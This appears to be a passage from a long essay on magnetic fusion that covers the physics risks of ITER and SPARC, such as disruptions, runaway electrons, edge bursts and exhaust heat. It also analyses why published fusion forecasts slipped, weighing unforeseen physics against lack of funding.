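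The formulas fitted to data have the longer record, and most of their errors have been optimistic. The Alcator scaling failed under strong heating, the 1993 formula overestimated confinement in JET when it was fitted without JET's data, and Hammett wrote in 2004 that newer data had confirmed that the scalings behind the first ITER design were too optimistic. These errors were large enough that a plasma predicted to ignite could instead have a Q of 4, but they were much smaller than the errors of early turbulence theory.

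Theorists mostly made the opposite mistake and overestimated losses. Their trapped-ion instability never caused the losses they feared, and the 1995 model overestimated turbulence by a factor of three. Their predictions have also improved more. Hammett reported that by 2004 gyrokinetic simulations reproduced the temperature gradients in many plasmas to within the experimental error. But in *Possible gaps in ITER's foundations* (2006), Montgomery argued that builders of large tokamaks were mostly just trying things, with theory "largely having a decorative role", and that a tenfold gain was still wishful thinking.

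In 1996, the empirical formula with the panel's wider error was the better choice for a forecast, because its range included both the Texas result and the later corrections to it. Both methods now give a Q of about 10 for ITER, but they are not fully independent, because the simulations rely on pedestal models checked against the same tokamaks that supply the scalings. SPARC should test both methods before ITER does. At 10 keV its ρ* is about 1/480, between the values for JET and ITER, so a success there would still leave part of the extrapolation to ITER untested.

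## Disruptions, edge bursts and exhaust heat in reactor-size machines

ITER's plasma could damage the machine even if it holds heat as well as physicists predict. The energy stored in a plasma grows with its volume and pressure, while the area of the wall around it grows more slowly. JET stored about 15 megajoules, roughly the energy in half a litre of petrol. ITER is designed to store about 350 megajoules, which is about five times as much per square metre of wall as in JET.

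### Disruptions

In a disruption, a tokamak's plasma suddenly loses its heat and then its current. Physicists have seen disruptions since the 1960s. Most begin at depths where a magnetic field line closes on itself after a few trips around the ring. There the lines can break and rejoin to form magnetic islands. In *The Physics Role of ITER*, Rutherford (1997) explains that if islands at different depths grow until they overlap, heat can flow along the field lines from the core to the wall. The plasma then loses most of its heat within milliseconds.

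The plasma then loses its current. Having fallen from 10 keV to about 5 eV, it conducts electricity tens of thousands of times less well, so the current dies away in tens of milliseconds. Often the whole column also drifts up or down into the wall. Part of its current, called the halo current, then flows through the metal, and the magnetic field exerts a strong force on any metal that carries it.

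Rutherford compared the 1996 ITER design with JET and Alcator C-Mod, a compact machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The last column gives rough figures for the ITER now under construction, assuming the halo current takes the same share of the total.

| | C-Mod | JET | ITER, 1996 design | ITER now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat in the plasma (MJ) | 0.2 | 15 | 1,000 | 350 |
| Heat per square metre of plasma surface (MJ) | 0.03 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
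| Largest halo current (million amperes) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 10 | about 7 |

The damage a burst of heat does to a surface depends on the energy per square metre divided by the square root of the burst's duration. Tungsten begins to melt when this figure reaches about 50, with energy in megajoules and time in seconds. If ITER's plasma lost its heat in one millisecond and spread it evenly over the wall, the figure would be about 16. Disruptions never spread heat evenly, though, and a threefold concentration would bring the tungsten close to melting. JET's figure is about 3, so its heat would have to be concentrated sixteenfold to do the same.

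The forces also grow. A halo current of 7 million amperes crossing one metre of metal in a 5.3-tesla field pushes on it with a force equal to the weight of about 3,800 tonnes. ITER's whole vacuum vessel, without its internal parts, weighs 5,200 tonnes, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). In the 1990s a disruption in JET moved the vessel sideways by about 7 millimetres. If the sideways force grows with current, field and size, it could be more than ten times as large in ITER as in JET. Some later simulations predict less, because ITER's current should die away before the plasma can push for long. Rutherford wrote that ITER's designers were allowing for even the worst disruptions.

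JET provides the best record of how often disruptions happen and why. In the early 1990s they often ended more than one pulse in five. Peter de Vries and colleagues examined all 2,309 disruptions from the decade to 2010 and found that the rate had fallen from about 15 per cent to below 4. Most had a technical cause, such as a control error. The most common single cause was a magnetic island that stopped rotating with the plasma and then grew, and human error came second. An earlier study by the same group found that JET had become no less likely to disrupt close to its limits on current, density and pressure, but that its operators had become better at running it away from those limits.

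After engineers replaced JET's carbon wall with beryllium and tungsten, about 16 per cent of its pulses between 2011 and 2016 ended in unintended disruptions. Tungsten atoms that reach the core keep many of their electrons even at fusion temperatures, so they radiate strongly and can cool it until the current becomes unstable. JET's operators had run the machine for almost thirty years, but they had to relearn some of what they knew about avoiding disruptions.

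De Vries and colleagues estimated that, even with the carbon wall, JET could not have cut its disruption rate below about 0.4 per cent of pulses, because some disruptions came without warning. Allowing for human error and equipment failures raised this minimum to 1.6 per cent. At these rates, a power plant running two-hour pulses all year, about 4,400 in total, would have between 18 and 70 disruptions. It would have far more if the risk depends on running time, since JET's pulses lasted only about 20 seconds.

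ITER's main protection against disruptions is a system that fires frozen pellets into the plasma when one is about to happen. The pellets shatter against a bent tube just before they enter. Neon in the fragments radiates the heat as light in all directions, which keeps it from concentrating on a few spots. *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development* (Barabaschi, 2025) describes 27 injectors that fire pellets 28.5 millimetres across. The system passed its final design review in 2024, and engineers were then preparing it for manufacture. Tests on JET and seven other tokamaks helped shape the design but also revealed possible limits, including effects that stop fragments from penetrating deeply.

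ITER's operators will need to make the current decay over about 50 to 150 milliseconds. A faster decay induces dangerous currents in the structures around the plasma, and a slower one makes the halo currents too large. Neon speeds up the decay. The mitigation system must also fire in time, which requires a reliable warning. Software that predicts disruptions is trained on past ones. JET had thousands, but ITER can tolerate few at full current. In 2019 an American group trained a neural network on pulses from DIII-D and used it to predict disruptions in JET. It did moderately well, and better when the group added a few of JET's own disruptions to the training data.

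### Runaway electrons

Runaway electrons, which physicists in 1968 suspected had spoiled the Moscow group's temperature measurements, could puncture ITER's wall. When the plasma current collapses, the changing magnetic field drives a voltage around the ring. If 15 million amperes disappear in a tenth of a second, electrons gain roughly 1,000 volts on each trip around the ring, enough to bring runaways close to the speed of light.

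In a large machine they also multiply. Occasionally a runaway hits a slow electron so hard that both end up above the speed needed to run away. Marshall Rosenbluth and Sergei Putvinski, both working on ITER, published the theory of this avalanche in 1997. Each multiplication requires a fixed amount of voltage multiplied by time for each metre an electron travels. A collapsing current I supplies an amount proportional to I whatever the size of the ring, because a bigger ring has more magnetic flux but also a longer path. For a typical plasma the largest possible multiplication is about

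G ≈ exp(2.5 × I)

with I in millions of amperes.

The avalanche stops short of this figure if runaways come to carry much of the current, because the current then stops collapsing and the voltage falls. If the runaways end up carrying a current I_r, the seed current must have been about I_r × exp[−2.5 × (I − I_r)]. The last column below gives the seed current, calculated from this formula, that would turn two-thirds of a plasma's current into runaways.

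| Plasma | Current (MA) | Largest multiplication | Seed needed (amperes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tokamak | 1 | 12 | 290,000 |
| JET, typical pulse | 3 | 1,800 | 160,000 |
| SPARC | 8.7 | 3 billion | 4,000 |
| ITER | 15 | 2×10¹⁶ | 40 |

In a small tokamak, nearly a third of the current would have to turn into runaways by some other means before the avalanche could convert the rest. ITER would need a seed of only a few millionths of its current. Once it burns tritium, it will always have some seed electrons, because tritium emits fast electrons as it decays and gamma rays from the irradiated walls knock others loose. The multiplication figures are rough. Later calculations found that partly ionised neon strengthens the avalanche, but that a plasma drifting into the wall loses some of the magnetic flux that feeds the avalanche.

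Rutherford thought no tokamak of 1997 could produce a large avalanche of runaway electrons, and listed the potential for one as "No" for JET and "Yes" for ITER. JET did produce runaway currents of about a million amperes when physicists deliberately injected argon, but these relied on a large seed of runaway electrons created by the sudden cooling.

One way to stop the avalanche is to add so much gas that collisions slow every electron down. At ITER's expected voltage, that would take roughly 300 times the normal density, which is hard to achieve in a few milliseconds. Physicists found a gentler method in experiments on DIII-D and JET. When they fired hydrogen or deuterium into an existing runaway beam, a fast instability scattered the electrons over a wide area of wall and the beam did little damage. According to Barabaschi, the method works only up to a certain pressure, and neon-doped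 hydrogen pellets may help ease the limits found in the tests. Neon is again a compromise, since it protects the wall from heat but makes runaways harder to avoid. ITER's new tungsten wall can take more heat, so operators can use less neon.

SPARC's designers have added a coil that protects against runaway electrons without a trigger. It is shaped so that the collapsing plasma current induces a current in it, and the resulting field breaks up the magnetic surfaces, letting fast electrons escape before they multiply. Simulations suggest it could prevent a runaway beam entirely, but nobody has tested such a coil in a machine of this kind.

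### Edge bursts

The regular bursts at the edge of an H-mode plasma, called edge-localised modes or ELMs, begin with the steep fall in pressure across its insulating layer. This pressure gradient drives an electric current along the edge, and the gradient and current together eventually make the layer unstable. The layer then throws out filaments of hot plasma, the gradient relaxes and the cycle starts again.

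ELMs are useful in medium-sized tokamaks because they flush out impurities and the walls can withstand them. The energy an ELM releases is a fraction of the energy stored in the edge layer. Comparisons between machines in the early 2000s showed that this fraction rises from around 5 per cent to 15 or 20 per cent as collisions at the edge become rarer. ITER's edge will be so hot that collisions will be very rare. If each burst released a fifth of the roughly 100 megajoules stored there, that would be about 20 megajoules, compared with about 1 megajoule for the largest bursts in JET.

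In a reactor-size machine, edge bursts called ELMs would occur once or twice a second, or several hundred times in a 400-second pulse. Tests on samples showed that repeated bursts of around half a megajoule per square metre crack tungsten and melt the edges of tiles. ITER's physicists therefore concluded that each ELM must release less than about 1 megajoule.

No existing machine can test the complete problem. Rutherford explained that a present-day tokamak can match ITER's low collision rate or the density ITER needs to protect its exhaust, but not both at once, because at that density its plasma is too cool for collisions to be as rare. He added that ELMs are more violent in machines running far above the minimum heating power for H-mode than in those running just above it, as ITER will.

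One remedy is to fire small pellets into the edge. Each pellet sets off a burst, so frequent pellets replace a few large ELMs with many small ones. Cutting each burst from 20 megajoules to less than 1 would take at least twenty times as many bursts. Another remedy is to use coils to add small ripples to the magnetic field at the edge. In 2004 Todd Evans and colleagues reported that such ripples had completely suppressed large ELMs in DIII-D. Groups in Germany, China and South Korea later achieved suppression too, and ITER will have 27 coils inside its vessel for this purpose. The method works only in certain ranges of density and twist, and it usually reduces density or confinement somewhat. Some machines can also run with good confinement and no large ELMs, but physicists have not yet combined this with everything else a reactor needs.

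### The exhaust stripe

Heat that leaves the plasma gradually is also a problem. Just outside the last closed magnetic surface, particles stream along field lines to the divertor plates far faster than they drift outwards, so nearly all the exhaust heat lands in a narrow stripe around the ring.

In 2013 Thomas Eich of Garching and colleagues combined infrared measurements from six tokamaks, including JET, and found that the width of the stripe did not depend on machine size, although physicists had long expected it to. The width depended mainly on the field that the plasma's own current produces, and was inversely proportional to it. Their fit gives about 1 millimetre for ITER at full current, measured at the outer edge of the plasma. Goldston had just proposed that the width is set by how far ions drift across the surfaces while they flow towards the divertor, which is about a millimetre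 for ITER.

If the stripe of exhaust heat stays the same width in larger machines, its area grows only in proportion to the radius of the ring, while the fusion power grows with the volume. In ITER about 100 megawatts will cross the plasma's edge. If two-thirds of it goes to the outer plate in a stripe 1 millimetre wide, the flow is about 1,700 megawatts per square metre. Spreading the field lines and tilting the plates enlarges the area ten to twenty times, which still leaves around 100 megawatts per square metre. According to Barabaschi, the tungsten plates must withstand 10 to 20 megawatts per square metre. Engineers also have to align hundreds of thousands of tiles so precisely that no edge sticks out and melts.

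Simulations suggest that ITER's heat stripe may be wider than Eich's formula predicts. In 2017 a group led by Choong-Seock Chang at Princeton modelled the particles at the plasma's edge with a gyrokinetic code. The code reproduced the narrow stripes of existing machines, but for ITER at full current it gave a width of nearly 6 millimetres. In the simulation, ITER's plasma is so large compared with its ions' orbits that a different kind of turbulence takes over at the edge and spreads the heat. Alcator C-Mod reached a current-driven field as strong as ITER's, and its stripe was as narrow as the formula predicts. But C-Mod was a small machine, so if the turbulence depends on size, C-Mod could not have shown it, and only ITER can settle the question.

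Either way, the operators will need to add neon or a similar gas to the divertor, where it radiates the heat over a much larger area before the plasma touches the plates. Rutherford expected this to reduce the peak load in the 1996 design from 30 megawatts per square metre to between 5 and 10. Existing tokamaks use the method routinely, at lower power and in smaller volumes. A narrower stripe needs more gas, but too much can spoil the confinement or cause a disruption.

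### A plasma that heats itself

In ITER the helium nuclei from fusion will do most of the heating. They carry a fifth of the fusion power, so their share of the total heating is Q/(Q + 5), where Q is the gain, the ratio of fusion power to external heating power. That share was about 11 per cent at JET's record gain of 0.64. It was about 6 per cent in JET's last tritium campaign, by the figures in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024). It rises to two-thirds at a gain of 10 and four-fifths at the gain of 20 that a power plant would need.

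The first concern is that the helium nuclei could stir up the plasma. Magnetic fields carry waves, much as a plucked string does, and in ITER these waves travel at about 7,000 kilometres per second. New helium nuclei move at about 13,000, and as they slow down they pass through speeds at which they can push the waves along. If many waves grow and overlap, they can pass the nuclei from one to the next until they leave the plasma, taking their heat with them. Rutherford compared the two cases:

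| | TFTR | ITER, 1996 design |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure of the fast helium nuclei, as a share of the magnetic pressure at the centre | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| Number of unstable waves | few | many |
| Where the waves could grow | separate places, no overlap | across much of the plasma |
| Loss of helium nuclei | insignificant | possibly large |

In TFTR the waves appeared only after the heating beams, which normally damp them, were switched off. Rutherford expected small losses in ITER's standard plasma and larger ones in some others. In 2022 JET physicists reported that fast ions had set off waves of this kind while turbulence weakened and confinement improved. But those ions came from outside heating and were far fewer than ITER's fusion will produce.

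The second concern is control. A hotter plasma fuses faster and so heats itself more, which means its temperature might run away. The loss of confinement under heating, which dismayed physicists in the 1980s, prevents this and should help to keep ITER steady. In the standard formula, confinement time falls as heating power raised to the 0.69, so stored energy rises only as heating power raised to the 0.31. Fusion power grows roughly as the square of stored energy, or as heating power raised to the 0.62. Ten per cent more heating therefore produces only about 6 per cent more fusion, and the extra heat dies away.

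Operators will have less control over the plasma in ITER than in today's machines, where they decide how much heat to add and where. In ITER, the plasma's own temperature and density will largely determine both. The pulses will also be long enough for the current to rearrange itself and for helium from the fusion reactions to build up and dilute the fuel, which Rutherford estimated would take about 20 seconds in the 1996 design. JET's best tritium pulses lasted only a few seconds.

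### Whether disruptions rule out the tokamak

Some physicists think the tokamak is the wrong machine for a power plant. Matthews, who led the replacement of JET's wall, is one of the sharper critics. In *Fusion’s public-relations drive is obscuring the challenges that lie ahead* (2024), he writes that large ELMs and disruptions were routine in JET and sometimes melted parts of the wall, and that such events would make a power plant "inoperable". A plant would need about 50 times JET's stored energy. He is even more doubtful about STEP, a compact power plant that Britain wants to build by 2040, because its plasma would hold about 5,000 times the energy achieved in its small predecessor and its walls would face far higher loads than ITER's.

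Allen Boozer, one of the theorists who rescued the stellarator in the 1980s, argues that ITER has to worry about runaway-electron events that happen once in a thousand pulses, which experiments on smaller machines can easily miss. He recommends stellarators, which have no large plasma current to collapse. Several companies now plan stellarator power plants partly for this reason.

Defenders of the tokamak reply that JET's operators cut their disruption rate by three quarters in a decade, that most disruptions began with faults a mature machine can remove, and that pellets can soften the rest. The first two points are fair, but the record with the metal wall shows that the gains can disappear when a machine changes. The pellets depend on a system that nobody has tried on a plasma with ITER's current. Disruptions don't prevent ITER from doing its experiments, since engineers can limit the number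 at full current and repair what breaks. They are a much stronger objection to a plant that has to sell electricity nearly every day.

Other sceptics rely on different arguments. Manheimer (2022), in *Fusion breeding and pure fusion development*, expects every fusion start-up to fail and sees almost no chance of pure fusion power this century. He wants to use fusion neutrons to make fuel for ordinary nuclear reactors, which a much weaker plasma could do. He also argues that there is no hurry because he denies, against the evidence, that there is a climate crisis. John Holdren, a former science adviser to the American president who wrote the Belfer Center notes, would bet against a commercial reactor before 2050, mainly because of neutron damage, tritium and cost.

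### ITER's new wall and timetable

These obstacles affected ITER's design more than its schedule. ITER Organization's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) attributes the latest delay to the Covid-19 pandemic, parts that were harder to make than expected, poor quality control and optimistic planning. Some joints of the vacuum vessel had the wrong shape, and corrosion cracked cooling pipes on the thermal shields. According to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*, the French nuclear regulator also halted assembly for a time in 2022 over radiation shielding.

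| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| First plasma, a brief test at 0.1 million amperes | 2025 | dropped |
| Start of research | | 2034 |
| Fusion in deuterium alone | about 2035 | 2035 |
| Full magnetic energy and current | 2033 | 2036 |
| Start of deuterium-tritium operation | 2035 | 2039 |

The original target for first plasma was 2018. The 2024 plan drops the early test and starts with a more complete machine, with much of the added equipment there because of disruptions. During the first research phase, a temporary wall without water cooling will line the vessel, so if a disruption or a runaway beam damages it, no water can leak into the vacuum and delay the tritium experiments. Operators will also test the pellet system at full current during this phase. The final wall will have thicker armour where runaways are most likely to strike.

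Both walls will be tungsten, although ITER's engineers had already completed several full-scale prototypes of beryllium panels. Beryllium is light, so a little of it in the plasma does little harm, but it is toxic and forms dust, according to ITER Organization's *2023 ITER Annual Report*. It also melts at about 1,290 degrees, against about 3,420 for tungsten. In ITER Organization's *Press conference*, Pietro Barabaschi, the project's director-general, said, "You will not find a fusion reactor project that plans to use beryllium." Tungsten's drawback is the radiation that troubled JET, because a few tungsten atoms for every 100,000 ions can cool the core badly. ITER will have more microwave heating, partly to keep tungsten from collecting in the core, and equipment to coat the wall with boron.

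ITER is now about six months ahead of its 2024 plan. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that on 25 and 26 November 2026 the crew lowered the seventh of the machine's nine sections into place between two others, with less than 5 centimetres to spare on each side. The project expects to install the last section in the spring of 2027, and workers must then weld all nine together. Voltgrid News rightly calls this progress in construction and not in physics. ITER will not experience a disruption at 15 million amperes until about 2036.

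### SPARC's progress

SPARC should encounter several of these obstacles sooner. Its plasma has a volume of only about 20 cubic metres, compared with ITER's 830, but its strong magnetic field lets it hold a very high pressure. The plasma should store about 22 megajoules, or a third of a megajoule per square metre of surface, which is much closer to ITER's figure than to JET's. The field produced by its plasma current is about twice ITER's, so by Eich's formula its exhaust stripe should be only about half as wide. The designers plan to sweep the stripe back and forth across the plates during each pulse to spread the heat.

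In 2021 Commonwealth Fusion Systems expected its SPARC machine to produce net energy by 2025. In August 2026 its chief executive said SPARC was about 80 per cent complete (Trabish 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). That same week Shankland (2026), writing for the company in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, said operation would begin "in coming months". By then the company had tested 13 of the 18 large coils that produce the main magnetic field, and an engineer described them as practically identical.

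Shankland describes two routes to a gain above 1. The operators could run in H-mode with a weaker field, or use the full 12.2 tesla and stay in L-mode, which has no large ELMs. But the full field also allows the full current, at which a disruption could multiply runaway electrons about three billion times. The company plans to begin with gentle plasmas and raise the power gradually.

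## How the surprises moved the forecasts

The SPARC and ITER tokamaks will each operate in conditions that no earlier machine has reached. Fusion researchers have moved into new conditions at least six times since 1951, and each time got a result that most of them had not expected.

| Step | Expected | Found | Did anyone predict it? | News | Time to a remedy | Effect on forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
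| Pinches with large currents, 1951–58 | The current would hold the plasma still | Kinks and necks broke it up | Yes, theorists calculated the kink in 1954 | Bad | About 10 years, with the tokamak's strong outside field | "A few years" in 1956 became 20 or more in 1958 |
| Model C stellarator, 1961 | A wider plasma would last long enough to show fusion | Losses near the Bohm rate, growing with temperature | Partly, since smaller stellarators already leaked | Bad | About 8 years by switching to tokamaks, 20 in stellarators | No timetable in the American plan of 1966 |
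| T-3 tokamak, 1968 | Losses near the Bohm rate, in most Western opinion | 30 or more Bohm times | The stability, but not the slow leak | Good | None needed | Dates between 1990 and 2000 |
| PLT with strong beams, 1978 | Severe losses from trapped ions | 6.5 keV and much smaller losses | No, theory had predicted the opposite | Good | None needed | More money and a higher goal for TFTR |
| Beam heating above the current's own, 1980–84 | Confinement as good as before | Confinement fell as the heating rose | Critics warned in 1977 that data were missing | Bad | About 2 years for a partial one, H-mode | Nobody could promise ignition |
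| ASDEX with a divertor, 1982 | Ordinary poor confinement | Confinement doubled | No | Good | None needed, though it brought edge bursts | Kept JET close to its goal |
| ITER at full current | A gain of 10, with dangerous disruptions | Not yet known | | | | Changed the design more than the dates |

Good and bad news came equally often. Physicists had some warning of every bad result but almost none of the good ones, apart from the stability of T-3. They could not predict how large the bad effects would be. Peierls had worried about a fast leak in 1946, for example, but nobody could tell Spitzer how fast it would be in Model C.

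The first two setbacks clearly moved the forecasts. The expected date went from about 1960 to 1978 or later, and then the American government stopped giving one. From 1968 to 1980 the most common date stayed near 2000, so the good news from T-3 and PLT kept the date from slipping but didn't bring it much closer. It began to slip again in the 1980s, but by then confinement had disappointed and budgets were falling, so the cause is harder to identify.

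### Formulas carried outside their range

In most of these steps, somebody used a formula outside the conditions under which it had worked. Thonemann extrapolated from a stable pinch at 2,000 amperes to one at 200,000. JET's planners took a formula from tokamaks heated only by the plasma current and applied it to one also heated by powerful beams. Physicists who thought Bohm diffusion was universal made the same mistake, but it made them too pessimistic.

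The size of the resulting error depends on how far the formula has to reach. Classical confinement time rises as the square root of the temperature, and Bohm's falls in inverse proportion to it. If the two formulas agree exactly for a plasma at 50 eV, they differ at a temperature T by a factor of

(T/50 eV)^(3/2)

At 10 keV that is about 2,800. In general, if a formula's exponent is wrong by δ and a designer extrapolates by a factor F, the forecast is wrong by a factor of F^δ. A small error in the exponent affects the forecast little within the range of the data but a great deal outside it.

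A formula can also omit a quantity, as the formulas of the 1970s omitted heating power. Goldston's rule gives the confinement time as τ = C × I/√P, where C is a constant, I is the current and P is the heating power. Without beams, P is the current times the voltage V round the ring, so the rule becomes τ = C√(I/V), which has no power term. At the usual voltage of around 1 volt, a plasma with 3 million amperes gets 3 megawatts from its current. Adding 20 megawatts of beams multiplies the power by nearly eight, which under Goldston's rule cuts the confinement time to about 36 per cent of its former value. A formula fitted to plasmas without beams predicts no change. These figures are rough because real plasmas without beams do not follow Goldston's rule exactly.

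H-mode fits this pattern less well. It appears only above a threshold of heating power, so even careful fitting of data from below the threshold could not have revealed it.

### Forty years of published forecasts

Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, plotted forecasts published between 1986 and 2025, comparing the year of each forecast with the date it gave for fusion. They fitted separate straight lines to the forecasts of a demonstration or pilot plant and to those of commercial power. Fusion would arrive when the date given by a line equals the year of the forecast. They conclude from the plot that a conventional magnetic reactor will not be available in the foreseeable future. Both physicists favour other routes to fusion, and Rafelski is a co-inventor on patents for some of them.

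The points come from three publications: ITER's 2025 plan, a 2024 survey of fusion technology by Mohamed and colleagues, and the main source, *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* by Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023). Takeda and his colleagues searched articles and reports for phrases such as "years away", found 45 publications from 1986 to 2022, and recorded each one's estimate of how far off fusion was. They acknowledge that the search was not systematic.

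If fusion were always 30 years away, the time remaining would stay constant and the forecast date would move back by one year every year. In the straight-line fits of Takeda and colleagues, the time remaining shrinks by 0.25 years per year for a demonstration plant and by 0.43 for a commercial one. The forecast date therefore slips by about 0.75 and 0.57 years per year. (One sentence of their article swaps the two slopes, but their table and list of quotations agree with the order given here.)

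Extending the lines gives a commercial plant in about 2100 and a demonstration plant in about 2105, although the demonstration plant should come first. The lines are too uncertain to extrapolate this way. Each accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation, and neither slope differs significantly from zero, so the fits are consistent with fusion having stayed the same number of years away.

Another weakness of the data is that at least 13 of the 46 quotations only repeat the joke about fusion or something close to it. Takeda and colleagues counted these as forecasts, assuming that a writer who quotes the joke shares the sentiment. Without the 11 such entries about commercial power, the forecast time remaining shrinks by about 0.6 years per year. That slope is still not significant, because only 15 points are left.

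The joke is hard to date. Popik, in *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be*, found it in *BusinessWeek* in 1990, where the physicist Robert Park quoted it and added that fusion now seemed to be 60 years away. Popik thinks it copies an older saying that Brazil is the country of the future and always will be. The idea is older than the 1990 quotation. At a panel discussion at Oak Ridge in 1986, a speaker remarked that commercial fusion always seemed to be 25 or 30 years away. A reporter for Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?* could not find the origin in 2026, but found a researcher who remembered a similar remark from the 1960s that put fusion 50 years away.

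Curved lines fit the data better than straight ones, and these fits are statistically significant. For a demonstration plant they give these results:

| Year | Years remaining | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 | about 2012 |
| 2003 | 28.3 | about 2031 |
| 2013 | 27.8 | about 2041 |
| 2023 | 17.8 | about 2041 |

On this fit, the forecast date for a demonstration plant slipped 19 years in the first decade, about 10 in the second and not at all in the third. The first figure is uncertain because the list contains only two such forecasts from before 2004. Forecasts of commercial power were most pessimistic in 2001, when they put it 53 years away. Forecasters were still pessimistic in 2009. Dittmar wrote in *The Future of Nuclear Energy* (2009) that even the most optimistic believers expected no commercial prototype until after 2050. He thought there would never be one.

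Takeda and colleagues attribute the recovery to the JET and JT-60 results of the late 1990s and, later, to private companies. Takeda co-founded one of those companies, but the recovery is visible in the list itself. The recovery shows only that forecasters have become more hopeful, as they also did after T-3.

The list begins in 1986, after most of the plasma surprises had occurred, but official American dates for a demonstration plant go back further. ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) set out budgets and schedules for fusion development. According to Dean's *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004), these could have put a demonstration plant on the grid by 2000 if the government had built a series of test reactors on time. An advisory panel in 1990 chose 2025, and the National Academies in 2021 wanted a pilot plant running by 2040.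 The date slipped 25 years between 1976 and 1990, but only 15 years between 1990 and 2021.

### Turchi's rule and the outside view

In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) proposes a replacement for the joke about fusion forecasts. Over his 60 years around plasma physics, he heard that a reactor was always as many years away as the research was old, so it was 10 years away when the research was 10 years old and 20 years away when it was 20.

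Forecasts of the time left until fusion power have sometimes roughly matched the time already spent since 1951. In 1971, after 20 years, Post expected fusion to be in full swing in 19 more, and in 2001, after 50 years, the fitted forecast put commercial power 53 years away. The match was weaker in 1980, when, after 29 years, Congress passed a law aiming at a demonstration plant in 20. Recent forecasts don't fit the pattern, since they put a demonstration plant only 18 years away after more than 70 years of work.

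The rule also has a version in probabilities. If an observer is equally likely to be at any point in the whole wait, the chance that it will end within the next r years, after t years have passed, is

r/(t + r)

The chance is one half when r equals t, which is Turchi's rule.

This is a simple outside view, a forecast based on how similar cases turned out rather than on the details of this one. Another outside view uses the record of earlier forecasts. If k forecasts have reached their target dates and all have failed, the rule of succession gives the next one a 1/(k + 2) chance of coming true. The table applies both methods to four dates. The forecast for 1985 comes from the Oak Ridge remark made a year later, and the one for 2026 comes from the curved fit.

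| Year | Forecast then current | Date by Turchi's rule | Chance of meeting the forecast, from time elapsed | Earlier forecasts already missed | Chance from the missed forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 1978 or later | 1965 | 74% | 0 | 1 in 2 |
| 1968 | about 1998 | 1985 | 64% | 1 | 1 in 3 |
| 1985 | about 2013 | 2019 | 45% | 3 | 1 in 5 |
| 2026 | about 2041 | 2101 | 17% | 8 | 1 in 10 |

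The missed forecasts are Post's of 1956 and 1971, Bhabha's, Mills's, Gould's, and the official dates of 2000 and 2025. In the eighth, published in Science News in 1968, the physicist David Rose expected full-scale development within five years and power on the grid 20 to 30 years later.

In 1958 and 1968 Turchi's rule would have been more optimistic than the forecasters. It predicts a long wait only after a long wait has already passed, and counting missed forecasts works only once forecasts have had time to fail. The obvious comparison in 1958 was uranium. Dittmar recounts that physicists discovered fission at the end of 1938 and were making electricity from it by 1954. Adding the same 16 years to 1951 would have put fusion power in 1967. Teller's guess that fusion would have no practical use before 2000 was much better.

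By 1985 both methods would have been useful, because they gave the forecast made at that time less than an even chance. Today they put the chance of a plant by about 2041 at between 10 and 17 per cent. That is probably too low, because the rule of succession treats the eight failures as independent, when several came from the same programme and the same mistaken assumptions. Neither method accounts for SPARC being nearly finished.

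Turchi warns against taking his own rule too seriously. People used to tell the same joke, with the same 30 years, about electric rocket engines, but hundreds of spacecraft now use them. He thinks engineers made progress on those engines because they could build and test new versions quickly, while fusion experiments have been too big and expensive for that. On this view, smaller machines would shorten the wait mainly by letting physicists find each surprise sooner.

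### Too little money

Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion centre, gives the rival explanation in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*. He writes that for much of the time governments funded fusion at a "sub-critical level". Budgets surged with the energy crisis of the 1970s and collapsed when oil prices fell. The programme then stagnated for 20 years because nobody was spending enough to solve all its problems. The strongest form of the argument is that a larger machine has a minimum price, so a government that pays half of it gets no machine and learns nothing about larger plasmas, however long it waits.

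The American record supports much of this. The 1980 law called for $20 billion over 20 years, but Dean writes that the government never carried it out. The panel that chose 2025 wanted the yearly budget to grow from $318 million in 1990 to $620 million in 1996. Congress instead cut it from $365 million in 1995 to $225 million in 1997, then ordered the closure of TFTR and withdrawal from ITER. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, the 1996 appropriation was 40 per cent below the request.

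The U.S. Department of Energy (1985) also gave a reason unrelated to plasma for abandoning the date of 2000, explaining in its new plan that energy and economic circumstances had changed and fusion had become less urgent. Carlos Romero Talamás, who runs a fusion company, told Gizmodo that many of his colleagues moved to other fields when funding was low and never came back, so the field lost practical experience that later funding could not quickly replace.

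People who blame funding for the delays often lead organisations that need it, which is a reason to look for evidence that could separate lack of money from unforeseen physics. If lack of money was the main cause, steps that governments fully funded should mostly have met their goals, and dates should have slipped mainly when budgets fell. If unforeseen physics was the main cause, well-funded machines should also have missed their goals.

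Model C was well funded but missed its goal badly, and with losses near the Bohm rate, a larger budget would not have helped. Governments also funded TFTR and JET before the budget cuts, yet TFTR missed its goal and JET needed the unforeseen H-mode to come close to its own. A lack of money cannot explain these results, although more funding might have produced them sooner.

In the 1990s, by contrast, large tokamaks were setting records, and the decade's most alarming result, the turbulence forecast for ITER, came from a calculation rather than a measurement. Forecasts for commercial power still became more pessimistic until 2001, while the American fusion budget fell and ITER's partners failed to agree on building it.

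Physics and funding are hardest to separate as causes of delay in the case of the Compact Ignition Tokamak, which lost its funding because of uncertainty about the plasma. Dean thinks magnetic fusion would probably have reached ignition by 2004 if the government had built the machine. A physics surprise can therefore delay fusion twice, first by spoiling a machine's performance and then by making the next one harder to fund.

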